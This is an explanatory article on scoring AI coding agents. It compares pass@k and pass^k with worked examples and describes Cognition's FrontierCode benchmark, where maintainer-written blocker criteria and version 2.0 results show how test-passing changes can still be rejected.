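Reading extra attempts can be a poor use of a developer's time. *How OpenAI Codex Works* reports that codex-1, the model behind Codex in 2025, solved 72.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 83.8% within eight. At those rates, the first attempt would fail on about 28 of 100 tasks, and seven more attempts would solve about 12 of those. A developer who kept reading until they found a correct patch would read all seven extra patches on each of the other 16 tasks. Even if they judged every patch correctly, they would read more than ten extra patches for each additional task solved. A reliable test suite could find the correct patches without anyone reading the failed ones.

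The same article says that the first-attempt score is the one that matters, because users get one attempt per task. This is reasonable for users who request only one, but Codex cloud users can ask for up to four. Logging the commands that open each attempt would be a good start on measuring how many of them users read. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a user describes requesting four versions, pasting them all into another OpenAI model and asking which one best fits the original request. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that even four complete code changes can be more than a person wants to compare.

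### When every attempt has to succeed

Pass@k assumes that one success is enough and that someone or something can identify it. An agent that updates a project's libraries every week without supervision has to succeed every time. The score for this case is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then

pass^k = *p*^k.

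An evaluator can estimate the chance that all k attempts succeed in much the same way as pass@k. With c successes among n attempts, C(c, k)/C(n, k) is the share of groups of k that contain only successes. For three successes in ten attempts and k = 2, this gives 3/45, or about 0.067. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0.09. That method overestimates on average because *x*^k curves upwards.

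Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on the other scores. Suppose agent A solves every task 70% of the time, while agent B always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A is better when there is a good filter, because at least one of its five attempts nearly always succeeds. Without a good filter, B is better for repeated work, because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

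However, pass^k describes repeated attempts at the same task. If a user gives either agent ten different tasks drawn at random, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, for both A and B, so pass@1 is enough to estimate this chance for a varied workload. In pass^k, k should be the number of times the user will rely on the agent to do the same job, regardless of how many suggestions the user would read. An agent needs a success rate of about 99% per attempt to have a 90% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

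### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Any weakness in the tests is also a weakness in all of these scores. Project maintainers can also reject a change that passes every test. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether maintainers would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

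The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, which a solution must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and other checks cover what those tests miss. One runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Another limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model grades qualities such as readability, and can also adapt the tests when a valid solution uses different names.

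One task asked for a new function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly, so a test of its output would have passed. But redirecting the new function's output later would split multi-line warnings, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and larger tasks. It puts more emphasis on requirements that an agent should infer without being told, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request didn't mention. The leading models at launch lost fewer points than the others compared with version 1.1:

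| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the solutions clear every blocker, because a solution that clears them all can still lose points for style. It doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes.

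FrontierCode suits agents that deliver one result. In the first version, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at each level of reasoning effort and averaged the runs, so one lucky success counted for only a fifth. They reported each model's best average across those levels, which favours the models slightly. The criteria only approximate a maintainer's decision, since maintainers don't review each submitted change. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, but outsiders can't easily check that figure because the tasks are kept private to prevent contamination.

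Blockers of this kind limit what repeated sampling can achieve. A filter that runs only the project's tests can't distinguish a change that a maintainer would merge from one that only works. More attempts don't help if they all share the same fault. For example, Lu and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 consistently wrote calls to the warning function in the rejected way.
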